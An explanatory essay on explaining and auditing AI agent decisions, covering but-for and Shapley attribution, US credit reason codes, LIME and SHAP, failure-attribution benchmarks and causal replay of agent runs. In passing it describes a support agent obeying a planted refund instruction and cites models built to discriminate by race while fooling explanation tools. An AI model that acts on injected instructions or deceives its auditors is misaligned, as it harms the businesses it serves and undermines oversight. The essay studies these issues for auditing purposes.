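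Only the list of minimal sufficient sets is different in all four rows. It is also the most useful for an approver, because it shows what would remain of the agent's case if one factor turned out to be false. But the list can become very long. If a decision has ten factors and any five are enough, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets, and somebody would have to group the factors or describe the pattern in words, as in "any five of these ten".

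### Today rather than next week

With the threshold back at 5, an approver might agree that the company should pay but wonder why it has to pay today, when the invoice isn't due until next week. The match and the history favour payment on either day, so by Lipton's condition they can't explain the choice between them. The discount can, because it is available only today. Without it, the agent would still have 5 points and would pay, but it would wait until next week because it would have no reason to pay early. The discount is therefore decisive for this question, despite its Shapley share of 1/6, although nothing about the run has changed.

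A factor is decisive for a contrast only if removing it leads to the alternative the approver named. Preventing the proposed action is not enough. Without the match, the agent would not pay today, but it would hold the invoice rather than pay it next week, so the match is not decisive for this contrast.

Sometimes no single removal does this. If payment needs 6 points, removing the discount leaves 5, so the agent holds. The discount is then the only reason for choosing today, but the agent would not have been willing to pay at all without it.

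### Adding the changed bank details

Now suppose the changed bank details take away 2 points, so the total falls from 7 to 5. If payment needs 5, the agent still pays, but losing any more points would stop it. The match, the history and the discount therefore all pass the but-for test, whereas earlier only the match did. The bank change is not a cause of the payment, since restoring the old details would only raise the total. Including it in the Shapley calculation gives the match 1/2, the history and the discount 1/3 each, and the bank change −1/6. These shares still add up to 1, and the negative share correctly shows that the bank change counted against payment.

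If payment needs 6 points, the agent holds the invoice, and the bank change is decisive for holding rather than paying. Following Wachter and colleagues, the company could tell the supplier that it would have paid if the bank details had not changed. That would be true but not very helpful to a supplier who really has changed banks. The company would help more by saying whether confirming the new account by phone would release the money, which an engineer would have to test separately.

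The agent might also give the bank change no weight. The results in the table would then stay the same, and the change would score zero on every test, so the approval request has to show the change separately.

### One reason forestalls another

Halpern describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

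An agent can produce the same pattern. For example, it might read a note from the finance director asking for this supplier's invoices to be paid on arrival, and propose payment without looking up the order. Without the note, it would have looked up the order, found the match and proposed payment anyway. An engineer who deletes the note and reruns the decision will still see it propose payment, and might conclude that the note made no difference, even though it was the only thing the agent acted on.

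Halpern and Pearl's definition handles this by including what happened along the way. In the actual run, the agent never looked up the order. If that stays fixed and the note is removed, the agent does not pay, so the note is a cause. The match is not a cause, because the agent had not seen it. Halpern stresses that this works only if the model of the situation contains a variable that differs between the two explanations. In a murder trial, that variable could be the side on which the bullet entered. For an agent, it is often an entry in the trace, such as the lookup, which the rerun alone would not reveal.

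Even then, the degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases are allowed. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a responsibility of 1 if one may suppose that Billy throws and misses, but 1/2 if that is unreasonable because he never misses. The note's responsibility would likewise be 1 or 1/2, depending on whether one may suppose that an agent with no note would also have skipped the lookup.

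### Money in the account

The agent would not have proposed payment if the company had not asked it to process invoices, if it had lacked a payment tool or, presumably, if the company had had no money. The request, the tool and the money each pass the but-for test at every threshold in the table, even those where none of the three listed factors passes. A finding that no factor was decisive therefore applies only to the factors on the list.

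Lawyers distinguish causes from conditions, such as the oxygen in a forest fire. Specifying the contrast, here between paying an invoice and holding it, rules out some conditions. The agent would have had the instruction to process invoices either way, so the instruction does not explain the choice. Somebody has to decide which of the remaining conditions to take for granted. Halpern leaves these out of the list of possible causes when building the model. This is reasonable as long as approvers can see the list, because one who knows that the account was nearly empty yesterday may not take the money for granted.

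Things that did not happen are even more numerous. Halpern describes a hospital patient who stays ill because nobody treated him. Any of a hundred doctors could have treated him, but it seems right to blame only his own doctor. Similarly, if the accounts agent pays a thief, a call to the supplier from anyone in the company might have prevented the loss. A policy that requires the agent to confirm new accounts would single out the agent's omission.

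### Factors that change together

Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, some variables change while the others stay constant, as is usual in the but-for test. Keeping the others constant may be impossible, or at least odd. In their loan example, a large rise in income might require a different career, and they suggest changing both so that the explanation is realistic.

Suppose the order quotes the discounted price. If an engineer removes the discount from the invoice alone, the amounts no longer agree, so the match disappears too. The total falls to 2, below the threshold of 5, so the agent holds and the discount looks decisive. If she also removes it from the order, the match remains, the total is 5 and the agent pays. Both are reasonable ways to test the decision without the discount, but they give opposite results, so she has to state in her report which one she used.

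Copies of a fact cause the reverse problem. The supplier's clean history may appear in a database and again in the agent's own notes. If an engineer deletes one copy, the agent can rely on the other, so the history seems irrelevant even when it was essential. She has to change the fact everywhere the agent could read it. Encrypted reasoning makes this harder because she can't search it for another copy.

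### Choosing the unusual factor

Several factors often pass the chosen test, and people then tend to pick the abnormal one. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they mention the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. Miller describes several experiments that support this. In one, by Kahneman and Tversky, people read about a man who died in a car accident and completed a sentence beginning "if only". In one version of the story he took an unusual route home, and in another he took his normal route but left early. People more often imagined changing the route in the first version and the departure time in the second.

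This habit is worth following because an approver already expects a proper invoice to match an order, so telling her about the match adds little. An unusual fact is more likely to change her mind. Halpern also uses normality in his definition of cause, which allows a factor to be tested only in imagined situations that are at least as normal as the real one. Under this restriction, a bodyguard who puts an antidote into unpoisoned coffee does not count as the cause of the drinker's survival.

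But what counts as abnormal depends on the observer. In a second study, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to take the side of the other driver's family, and they more often wished that this driver had acted differently. A clerk who handles several changes of bank details every week may not find one surprising, while a manager who rarely approves payments might. The agent's software usually has no information about either of them. Halpern has a related worry that, under his own method, whoever decides what is normal can rule out almost any cause.

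He answers that normality depends on how often things happen, moral judgements and agreed conventions, as well as taste. A company could judge it from records of past payments and written policy, which would make the choice of factor easier to defend but would not show what a particular approver expects. It seems safest to use abnormality only to decide which of the factors that pass the test to mention first. Otherwise an engineer looking for an unusual reason to pay might choose the bank change, which is the most unusual fact in the run but was never a reason to pay.

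### Stating the result

Someone who wants to report a decisive factor can proceed as follows.

1. Name the contrast. If the approver has not given one, use the other action the agent was most likely to propose, and let her choose a different one.
2. List the candidate factors and the conditions taken for granted. Say which facts had to change together.
3. Name the test. For an approver, the but-for test is the best place to start, because its result tells her what to verify. Check the trace for a reason that may have forestalled another.
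4. If one factor passes, state it. If several pass, say that all were needed, and put the most unusual first. If none passes, say so and describe the smallest combinations that would have been enough.

With the bank details left out again, the result for "pay rather than hold" could read like this.

| Points needed | What the request could say |
|---|---|
| 4 | No single factor settled this. Any two of the order match, the clean history and the discount would have been enough. |
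| 5 | The agent would have held the invoice without the order match. Losing only the history or only the discount would not have changed its decision. |
| 6 | The agent needed the order match, the clean history and the discount. Without any one of them it would have held the invoice. |

Each of these takes a sentence or two, so an honest answer need not be much longer than one that names a single factor. A design with room for only one factor would be accurate when payment needs 5 points, but when payment needs 4, it would have to show one of three factors, each of which the agent could have done without.

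## Ranking the inputs to a decision

With three factors and a known rule, an engineer can list every combination that would have been enough for payment. But a real decision may draw on dozens of inputs, and nobody can read the rule a language model follows. The usual substitute is to score each input by its effect on the outcome and rank them, so that an explanation can show the top few.

US lenders have produced rankings of this kind since the 1970s, because a lender that refuses someone credit has to tell them why.

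### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an application to disclose its specific "principal reasons". Lenders often call these reason codes because they pick them from a numbered list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

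The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is obscure, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently. She learns which factors lost her points, but not how many points she lost or what would have changed the decision.

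A lender can explain some refusals without ranking the factors. If a bankruptcy triggers automatic denial, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score included the same factors. Companies could explain their agents' decisions the same way. If a payment rule stops the agent from paying into any changed account, the explanation should name that rule, regardless of how the agent weighed everything else it read.

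Small differences in wording can make a reason false. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a mortgage applicant without permanent residence who earned enough, but whose bank doubted that the income would continue. The journal suggests giving the reason as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" and advises against "insufficient income" and "immigration status", since neither was the actual reason. An applicant who read "insufficient income" might look for a better-paid job, which would not address the bank's doubt.

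### What still applies in 2026

The CFPB also published two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on these notices and complex algorithms. Both were among the 67 documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025, the date given on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency cited its general policy against issuing guidance and did not question the documents' content.

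Much of what the circulars required is still in the commentary. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the rule that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors considered or scored. That rule remains, but the agency's reading of it for particular cases no longer stands. Skadden (2024), a law firm, reports an example from the circular in which an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, and "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a specific enough reason. A lender could still reach that conclusion from the commentary, but it can no longer rely on the agency's example.

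The CFPB raised good questions in an older post, *Innovation spotlight*. One was how accurate explanation methods are for complex models, according to RegReport's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). The CFPB has since archived the post under a banner that marks it as incomplete and directs readers to the 2022 circular, which has been withdrawn.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. The summary in its *12 CFR Part 1002* describes changes to the rules on discriminatory effects, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the statement of reasons. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

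### One applicant, two principal reasons

The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors where she falls furthest below it. The average can be that of applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or that of all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

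In this invented example, an applicant scores 70 points and needs 90.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | **10** | 34 | 14 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 22 | 7 | 36 | **21** |
| Total | 70 | 92 | 22 | 115 | 45 |

The principal reason is A if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and C if it compares her with all applicants, even though her application and the scoring system are the same in both cases. Most applicants do well on C, but people who barely passed usually did not, so a low score on C distinguishes her less from them. The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to someone who wants to apply again, because it shows how people near the pass mark got through.

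Neither ranking shows whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and a notice that names one factor doesn't either. If the applicant raised A to the average of those who just passed, she would have 80 points and the lender would still refuse her. Raising any two factors to that group's averages would give her at most 87 points, so she would need to raise all three. If the averages for all applicants were used instead, raising C alone would give her 91 points and she would pass, but raising only A or only B would not be enough.

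A lender whose model uses three factors could list them all, but a list of four covers a much smaller share of a large model. LexBlog reports that CFPB examiners found auto lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand variables in some cases. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that they properly selected which reasons to list, and the examiners directed them to test and validate their methods.

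### How LIME and SHAP produce a ranking

A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so it is easy to compare each factor's points with an average. But in most machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for ranking the inputs to such models, can both work by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME uses a simple model to approximate how a complicated one behaves near a single case.

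1. Software makes many altered copies of the case. For a text, it deletes words at random.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs to these outputs. The inputs with the largest coefficients go at the top of the ranking.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, the average effect of adding a factor across every possible order. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases, which form the baseline. The resulting shares satisfy

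φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

where f(x) is the model's output for the case and φᵢ is the share of input i. The shares therefore divide up the difference between this case and the baseline.

On a scorecard, each SHAP share is the applicant's points minus the baseline group's average. If the baseline is all applicants, the shares for A, B and C are −14, −10 and −21. If it is applicants who barely passed, they are −10, −5 and −7. A lender that replaces the commentary's methods with SHAP still has to choose a reference group, though the choice may be a software setting nobody has looked at.

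### Why the rankings conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in a 2022 paper. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations, such as different top features, a different order or opposite signs. They then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets and found the methods often disagreed. Practitioners who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on rules of thumb.

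The methods conflict partly because they measure different things. Suppose a lender's score adds 3 points for each year in the applicant's current job and 1 point for each year of credit history. An applicant has been in her job for 10 years, against an average of 9, and has 20 years of credit history, against an average of 5. LIME, fitted to the raw numbers of years, ranks the job first because its coefficient is 3 and credit history's is 1. SHAP ranks credit history first because it accounts for 15 points of her lead over the average applicant, and the job accounts for only 3. Both rankings are correct, since LIME measures how many points another year would add and SHAP measures how much each input raises her score above the average.

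Other differences come less from the applicant than from how each method works. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can produce different rankings. The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar to the applicant. SHAP has to fill in missing values, and when inputs are related, its ranking depends on whether the software preserves the relationship. Software that doesn't may test the model on a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history.

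A ranking can be stable under small changes and still be wrong. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained two models to separate job adverts in information technology from other adverts, then measured how much the ranking of words changed when they altered the input. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.86 for a simple model that gives each word or pair of words a weight and 0.61 for a small neural network. But a method that always ranked words alphabetically could also score close to 1, so these figures do not establish that either ranking was correct.

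### What the impossibility theorem covers

Even with a fixed baseline and no random variation, an approver may not be able to answer their question from the shares. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves a result of this kind for someone who sees only the shares and wants to infer how the model would respond if an input changed slightly.

A small example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose two models score a supplier by its number of past payments, and the baseline contains equal numbers of suppliers with 10, 20 and 30 payments.

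| Past payments | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Both models give a supplier with 20 payments a score of 5, one point above average, so SHAP gives the payment history +1 in each. Ten more payments would raise the score to 6 in model 1 and lower it to 1 in model 2, but an approver who sees only the +1 can't tell which will happen.

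The theorem extends this idea to models with many inputs, under three conditions. The attribution method must be complete, so its shares add up to the difference from the baseline. It must also be linear, so the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. Finally, the possible models must be varied enough to behave differently near the case being explained. SHAP meets the first two conditions, and neural networks easily meet the third. When all three hold, no rule for reading the shares can, in the worst case, predict the model's local behaviour better than random guessing.

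SHAP rankings can still be useful. A company's actual model may not be the worst case, and if the company knows that its model is a simple scorecard, the shares are easy to interpret. The shares also still correctly divide the difference from the baseline. The theorem does not apply directly to LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to that difference, but LIME may still be wrong. Most importantly, the theorem does not limit direct tests. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the example in the table, a single run with 30 payments would answer the question.

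In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of models that could have produced the decision. They prove that many popular explanation methods are uninformative when the possible models are complex. SHAP is uninformative even for decision trees, unless the trees are restricted further. A company can therefore learn more from an explanation if it already knows something about how its model behaves. It knows little about how a language model behaves, which is a good reason to rely on reruns.

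### Removing passages from what the agent read

An agent's inputs are mostly text, so it is natural to rank passages, such as an email, a database record or a line in the instructions. The simplest method is to remove one passage at a time.

1. Save the exact text the model received before it decided.
2. Split it into passages and run the decision many times with all of them in place.
3. Remove one passage, run the decision the same number of times, and record how much less often the agent proposes the same action.
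4. Put the passage back and repeat with the next one. Rank the passages by the size of the fall.

Engineers with access to the model's probabilities can instead measure how likely the model still is to give the original answer after the text is altered, which avoids many of the reruns. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random sets of sentences and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does with words. A few dozen altered texts can be enough even when the original has hundreds of sentences, if only a few of those sentences matter.

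Repeated passages can badly distort this ranking. Take the two copies of the supplier's clean history again, one in the database and one in the agent's notes. Suppose that, in 100 reruns each, the agent proposes payment this often:

| What the agent can read | Proposes payment |
|---|---|
| Both copies of the history | 90 |
| Agent's notes only | 88 |
| Database record only | 89 |
| Neither copy | 30 |
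| Both copies, but no order match | 50 |

Removing both copies lowers the count by 60, but removing only one lowers it by 1 or 2, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. An engineer who tests one passage at a time would therefore rank the order match first, because removing it lowers the count by 40, and conclude that the history hardly mattered.

Shapley shares don't fully solve this. If the engineer calculates them for the two copies and leaves everything else in place, the database record gets 30.5 points and the notes get 29.5. Both rank below the order match, which has 40, even though the fact they contain is more important, because the agent wrote that fact down twice. A weighted sum also fits these results badly. When fitted to the four combinations of the two copies, it predicts 104 payments in 100 reruns with both present. Putting the probabilities on another scale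 can prevent such impossible values, but a sum still can't represent that either copy is enough.

The engineer therefore has to find every copy before she can remove them together. Software can easily spot identical text, but paraphrases are harder to find, as are facts the agent could infer from something else, such as a clean history that follows from a list of earlier invoices. She can check the ranking by removing all the low-ranked passages at once. If the agent's decision changes, the ranking has missed something those passages share.

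### When the edited text looks wrong

Removing text can also leave the model with input it would never normally see. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from questions as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model gave the same answer while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The word "did" can't plausibly be the reason for that answer. Today's models are much stronger, but their response to a fragment still may not reveal how they used the full text.

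Someone can also exploit the difference between real records and altered copies. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes models built to discriminate by race on real records but follow a harmless rule on records that looked like altered copies. The explanations could then rank a harmless feature first. An agent that uses a capable language model may detect that a record is missing and respond to the gap, even if it was not built to deceive anyone.

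For the order match, an engineer could make at least three edits.

| Edit | What the agent then reads | What the rerun tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the result of the lookup | A lookup that returned nothing | How the agent reacts to a failed lookup |
| Delete the lookup and its result | No sign that it checked the order | Whether it pays without checking, or looks up the order again |
| Replace the order with one for €42,000 | An ordinary mismatch with the €48,000 invoice | Whether it would pay despite the mismatch |

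After the first edit, the agent may hold the invoice because a blank result looks suspicious, even if it would have paid without ever looking. A large fall would then overstate how much the match mattered. The replacement order is usually the best choice for an approver, who wants to know whether the agent would have noticed a wrong invoice. The engineer also has to correct any later note that says the amounts agree, or the agent will read contradictory information.

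A drawback of realistic replacements is that the answer depends on which one is used. The agent might tolerate an order for €47,900 but reject one for €42,000. The replacement is the basis for comparison, like the lender's reference group, so the explanation should state it: "With an order for €42,000, the agent held the invoice in 85 of 100 reruns."

### Why a ranking did not locate the fault in a run

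The rankings so far have each concerned a single decision, but Chaduvula and colleagues also tried one on complete agent runs to see whether it could explain why some had failed. They used 50 tasks from TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent searches for, changes and cancels flights for simulated customers, and 33 from AssistantBench, which requires web research. The airline agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and the web agent used GPT-4.1, both from 2025.

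Another model, GPT-5, read the trace of each run without access to the outcome. It marked whether the agent had violated any of six requirements, including tracking the task's state, choosing suitable tools, calling them correctly and recovering from errors.

On the airline tasks, poor state tracking was the clearest sign of failure. GPT-5 found it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The difference is 36 percentage points, or 49% in relative terms, which is the paper's headline figure. The counts are in some doubt because these percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, while the paper's overview lists 22 and 28.

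The researchers then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one per requirement, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. They used SHAP to rank the requirements by their contribution to the model's predictions. Following the user's intent ranked first, with an average absolute share of 0.473, then state tracking at 0.422 and correct tool calls at 0.415.

This ranking can help a developer decide what to investigate across many runs, but it averages absolute shares, so it doesn't show whether violating a requirement went with success or failure. The requirement for correct tool calls ranks near the top beside two requirements whose violation went with failure, yet runs that GPT-5 marked for incorrect tool calls succeeded more often than the others, 70% against 57%. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors the agent could recover from, perhaps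 in runs that attempted more complicated tool use.

The ranking could not show where a particular run went wrong, because the six values do not record individual steps. Suppose one agent loses track of a passenger's name in its second action and another confuses two flights in its twentieth. If both runs have the same six values, SHAP gives them identical explanations. SHAP also explains the simple model's prediction of success, not what the agent computed when it chose an action. The researchers accept that these shares describe correlations and do not identify what caused a particular run to fail.

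The researchers' preferred alternative, GPT-5's reading of the trace, can identify a particular action and the tool result that contradicts it. This is more useful to an investigator, but the experiment does not establish how often GPT-5 identifies the right action, because there was no independent record of where each run went wrong. The comparison was also uneven, since GPT-5 saw the complete trace and SHAP received only GPT-5's labels. On AssistantBench, poor tool choice appeared only in failed runs, but the web agent succeeded only twice, so this finding means only that neither successful run had it.

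The experiment doesn't rule out ranking the passages an agent read before a single action. Chaduvula and colleagues think LIME or SHAP could be informative at a single step if the explanation also includes the tools the agent could have chosen and what it knew at the time. But to do this for a failed run, an engineer first has to find out which step to examine.

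## Finding the step that settled the outcome

An agent has usually decided on an action before the step that carries it out, although that step is the obvious one to examine. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Because the agent made its choice in the step before the refund call, a developer who studied only the call would not learn why the agent chose to issue the refund.

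Later steps also tend to look worse than the one that caused the trouble. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one of their traces, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its several failed attempts to recover stand out more than the click. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a less visible error by a group of agents that had to count the films appearing in both of two rankings. The agents retrieved a correct table at step 12 but overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16, so they answered five instead of six at step 19.

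### The Who&When benchmark

Many researchers test their methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The runs come from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. For each run, a method has to name the responsible agent and the "decisive error step".

To define that step, let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. Call the result τ(t). The decisive error step is

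t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

The decisive mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. This but-for test relies on the generous assumption that the agents would make no further mistakes after the correction.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures in Who&When. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. They judged from the logs what a correction would have done, so a method's accuracy on Who&When measures how often it agrees with them.

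Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, averaged over short and long runs and over tests with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the task. Picking steps at random would have averaged 11.6%. On the long runs, which can reach 130 steps, accuracy was between 7% and 9%, and it fell almost to zero on the longest.

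Near misses were more common than exact matches. On the long runs, the model that read the whole log picked a step within five of the labelled one 43% of the time. An investigator could use that estimate to decide where to start reading, but an approver could not use it to explain the agent's decision.

### How much better are the results of late 2026?

Newer models do much better even with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Deng and colleagues had a model map how each step used earlier ones, then trace the failure back through that map. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ranked steps using the internal signals of a small open model, and passed part of each step's suspicion back to the earlier steps it drew on. This corrects for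 errors that carry over into later steps, and without it, accuracy on the short runs fell from 47.6% to 39.2%. *ReCast* (2026) and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) both train software to represent and rank steps.

| Source | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average of four settings | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 52.7% |
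| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, simple prompts | 43–52% short, 25–39% long |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Who&When, half of each group | 47.6% short, 34.5% long |
| *ReCast* | Who&When | 45.4% short, 33.3% long |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 | 27.1% |

The 90.9% is not comparable with the 14.2%. The failures in Who&When Pro are artificial. Its developers replayed the start of a recorded run and inserted one error, so they knew which step was wrong. Such errors seem to be much easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 whole logs with a simple prompt, it found the step in 17.9% of Who&When failures and 69.7% of Who&When Pro failures. Duan and colleagues' method also learns from labelled examples from each benchmark. On TraceElephant, whose failures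 occurred naturally, it found the step in only 27.1% of cases, although it had trained on other failures from the same collection.

The 52.7% figure is the closest to a fair comparison because it covers the same 184 failures. It gives more weight to the short runs, which make up about two thirds of the collection. With the same weighting, the 2025 result would be about 16%, so accuracy has roughly tripled. Some of that improvement comes from better models. Zheng and colleagues tested only about half of the collection, and GPT-5.6 Terra with a simple prompt found the decisive step in about 47% of those runs, short and long combined.

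Cost has also fallen. *CoLFA* (2026) reports slightly higher accuracy than the best competing method in each of its tests, while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that discarding unlikely steps first raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. Even the best method still disagrees with the experts on nearly half of the Who&When failures.

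### Why reading the log is not enough

All the methods in the table use only the record of a run, without rerunning it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that the record alone cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. In one collection of attacks on agents, the harmful content arrived through a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks. That figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled delivered the attack that way. After adjustment, they could not tell whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

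They want anyone who blames part of an agent's history to restore the run at that point, change only that part and let the agent continue. Liu and Li's (2026) survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, also treats such reruns as the strongest available evidence of what a step contributed.

Some researchers have rerun failed tasks with a correction in place. AgenTracer, a 2025 system, replaces an action with a known correct one, reruns the task and uses the results to train a model that evaluates new logs. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) corrected false claims in 141 failed runs of a scientific agent. They kept everything before the correction fixed, let the agent continue, and tried other corrections if it failed again. This fixed 65 runs (46.1%). For the other 76, they found no correction that worked within their limit on attempts, so a method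 that always names one decisive error may name one where none exists.

An agent that gets the right answer after a correction might have got it anyway on a second try, so an engineer should also rerun the original version for comparison. Another drawback of using corrections for approvals is that somebody has to know the correct action.

### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, can test a step without a correct action to put in its place.

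1. It treats the run as a causal model. At step k, the agent has a state sₖ, which is everything it can read. It draws an action aₖ from the actions the model might choose, and a tool returns a result oₖ. Each new state depends on the earlier actions and results. A function supplied by the developer then gives the outcome a score y between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the agent issued a refund it should not have.
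2. It keeps all steps before k as they were and changes one thing at step k.
3. It lets the agent decide everything after the change again, many times.
4. It counts the bad outcomes and calculates confidence intervals for their share and for the difference from the original run.
5. It does this for every step and compares the results.

There are five possible changes, or interventions.

| Intervention | Example in the payment run |
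|---|---|
| Resample the action | Let the agent choose again from the same text |
| Set the action | Make the agent ask for confirmation of the new account |
| Replace the tool's result | Return the old bank details |
| Edit the history | Remove a note that calls the new details verified |
| Switch the model | Let a different model continue from this step |

Resampling is the basic method. It reruns the agent from a chosen step with the same input, which shows how much the outcome depended on choices from that step onwards. Researchers also resample a model's written reasoning, which is a separate use of the same idea.

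The other interventions require more care. If the agent has already saved the new account in the supplier's file, an engineer who removes that step from the history must also restore the file. Otherwise, the agent will face a situation that could not have arisen. She should also keep track of who appears to have written each passage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. Changing the source raised the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

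### A payment run with six steps

In this invented example, the accounts agent takes six steps before it asks for permission to pay the €48,000 invoice. An engineer reruns the agent 20 times from each step, letting it choose again, and counts how often it proposes payment.

| Step | What the agent did | Proposes payment, of 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the invoice and matched it to the order | 9 | 26–66% |
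| 2 | Looked up the supplier and saw the changed bank details | 8 | 22–61% |
| 3 | Accepted the new details without asking anyone to confirm them | 8 | 22–61% |
| 4 | Checked the discount terms | 20 | 84–100% |
| 5 | Filled in the payment form | 20 | 84–100% |
| 6 | Proposed payment | 20 | 84–100% |

If the agent chooses again at step 3, it usually holds the invoice. If it keeps its original choice at step 3 and chooses again at step 4, it always proposes payment. Accepting the new bank details at step 3 therefore settled the outcome, and the payment call at step 6 did not change it.

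Redrawing step 1 or step 2 also turns most payments into holds, largely because the rerun repeats step 3 too. In most reruns from step 1, for example, the agent reaches the new bank details again and this time asks for confirmation. This makes the earlier steps seem as important as step 3. Shah points out that any early step can look important simply because an important one comes after it.

He solves this by looking for the point of commitment, the last step at which choosing again still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this case, it is step 3.

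One can see the same thing by subtraction. Let pₖ be the share of reruns from step k that end in a payment proposal. The agent's actual choice at step k changed the chance of payment by

pₖ₊₁ − pₖ

For step 1 this is 40% − 45%, or −5 points, a difference of one run that could easily be chance. For step 2 it is 0, and for step 3 it is 100% − 40%, or 60 points. The remaining steps contribute nothing.

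### Where the rule can mislead

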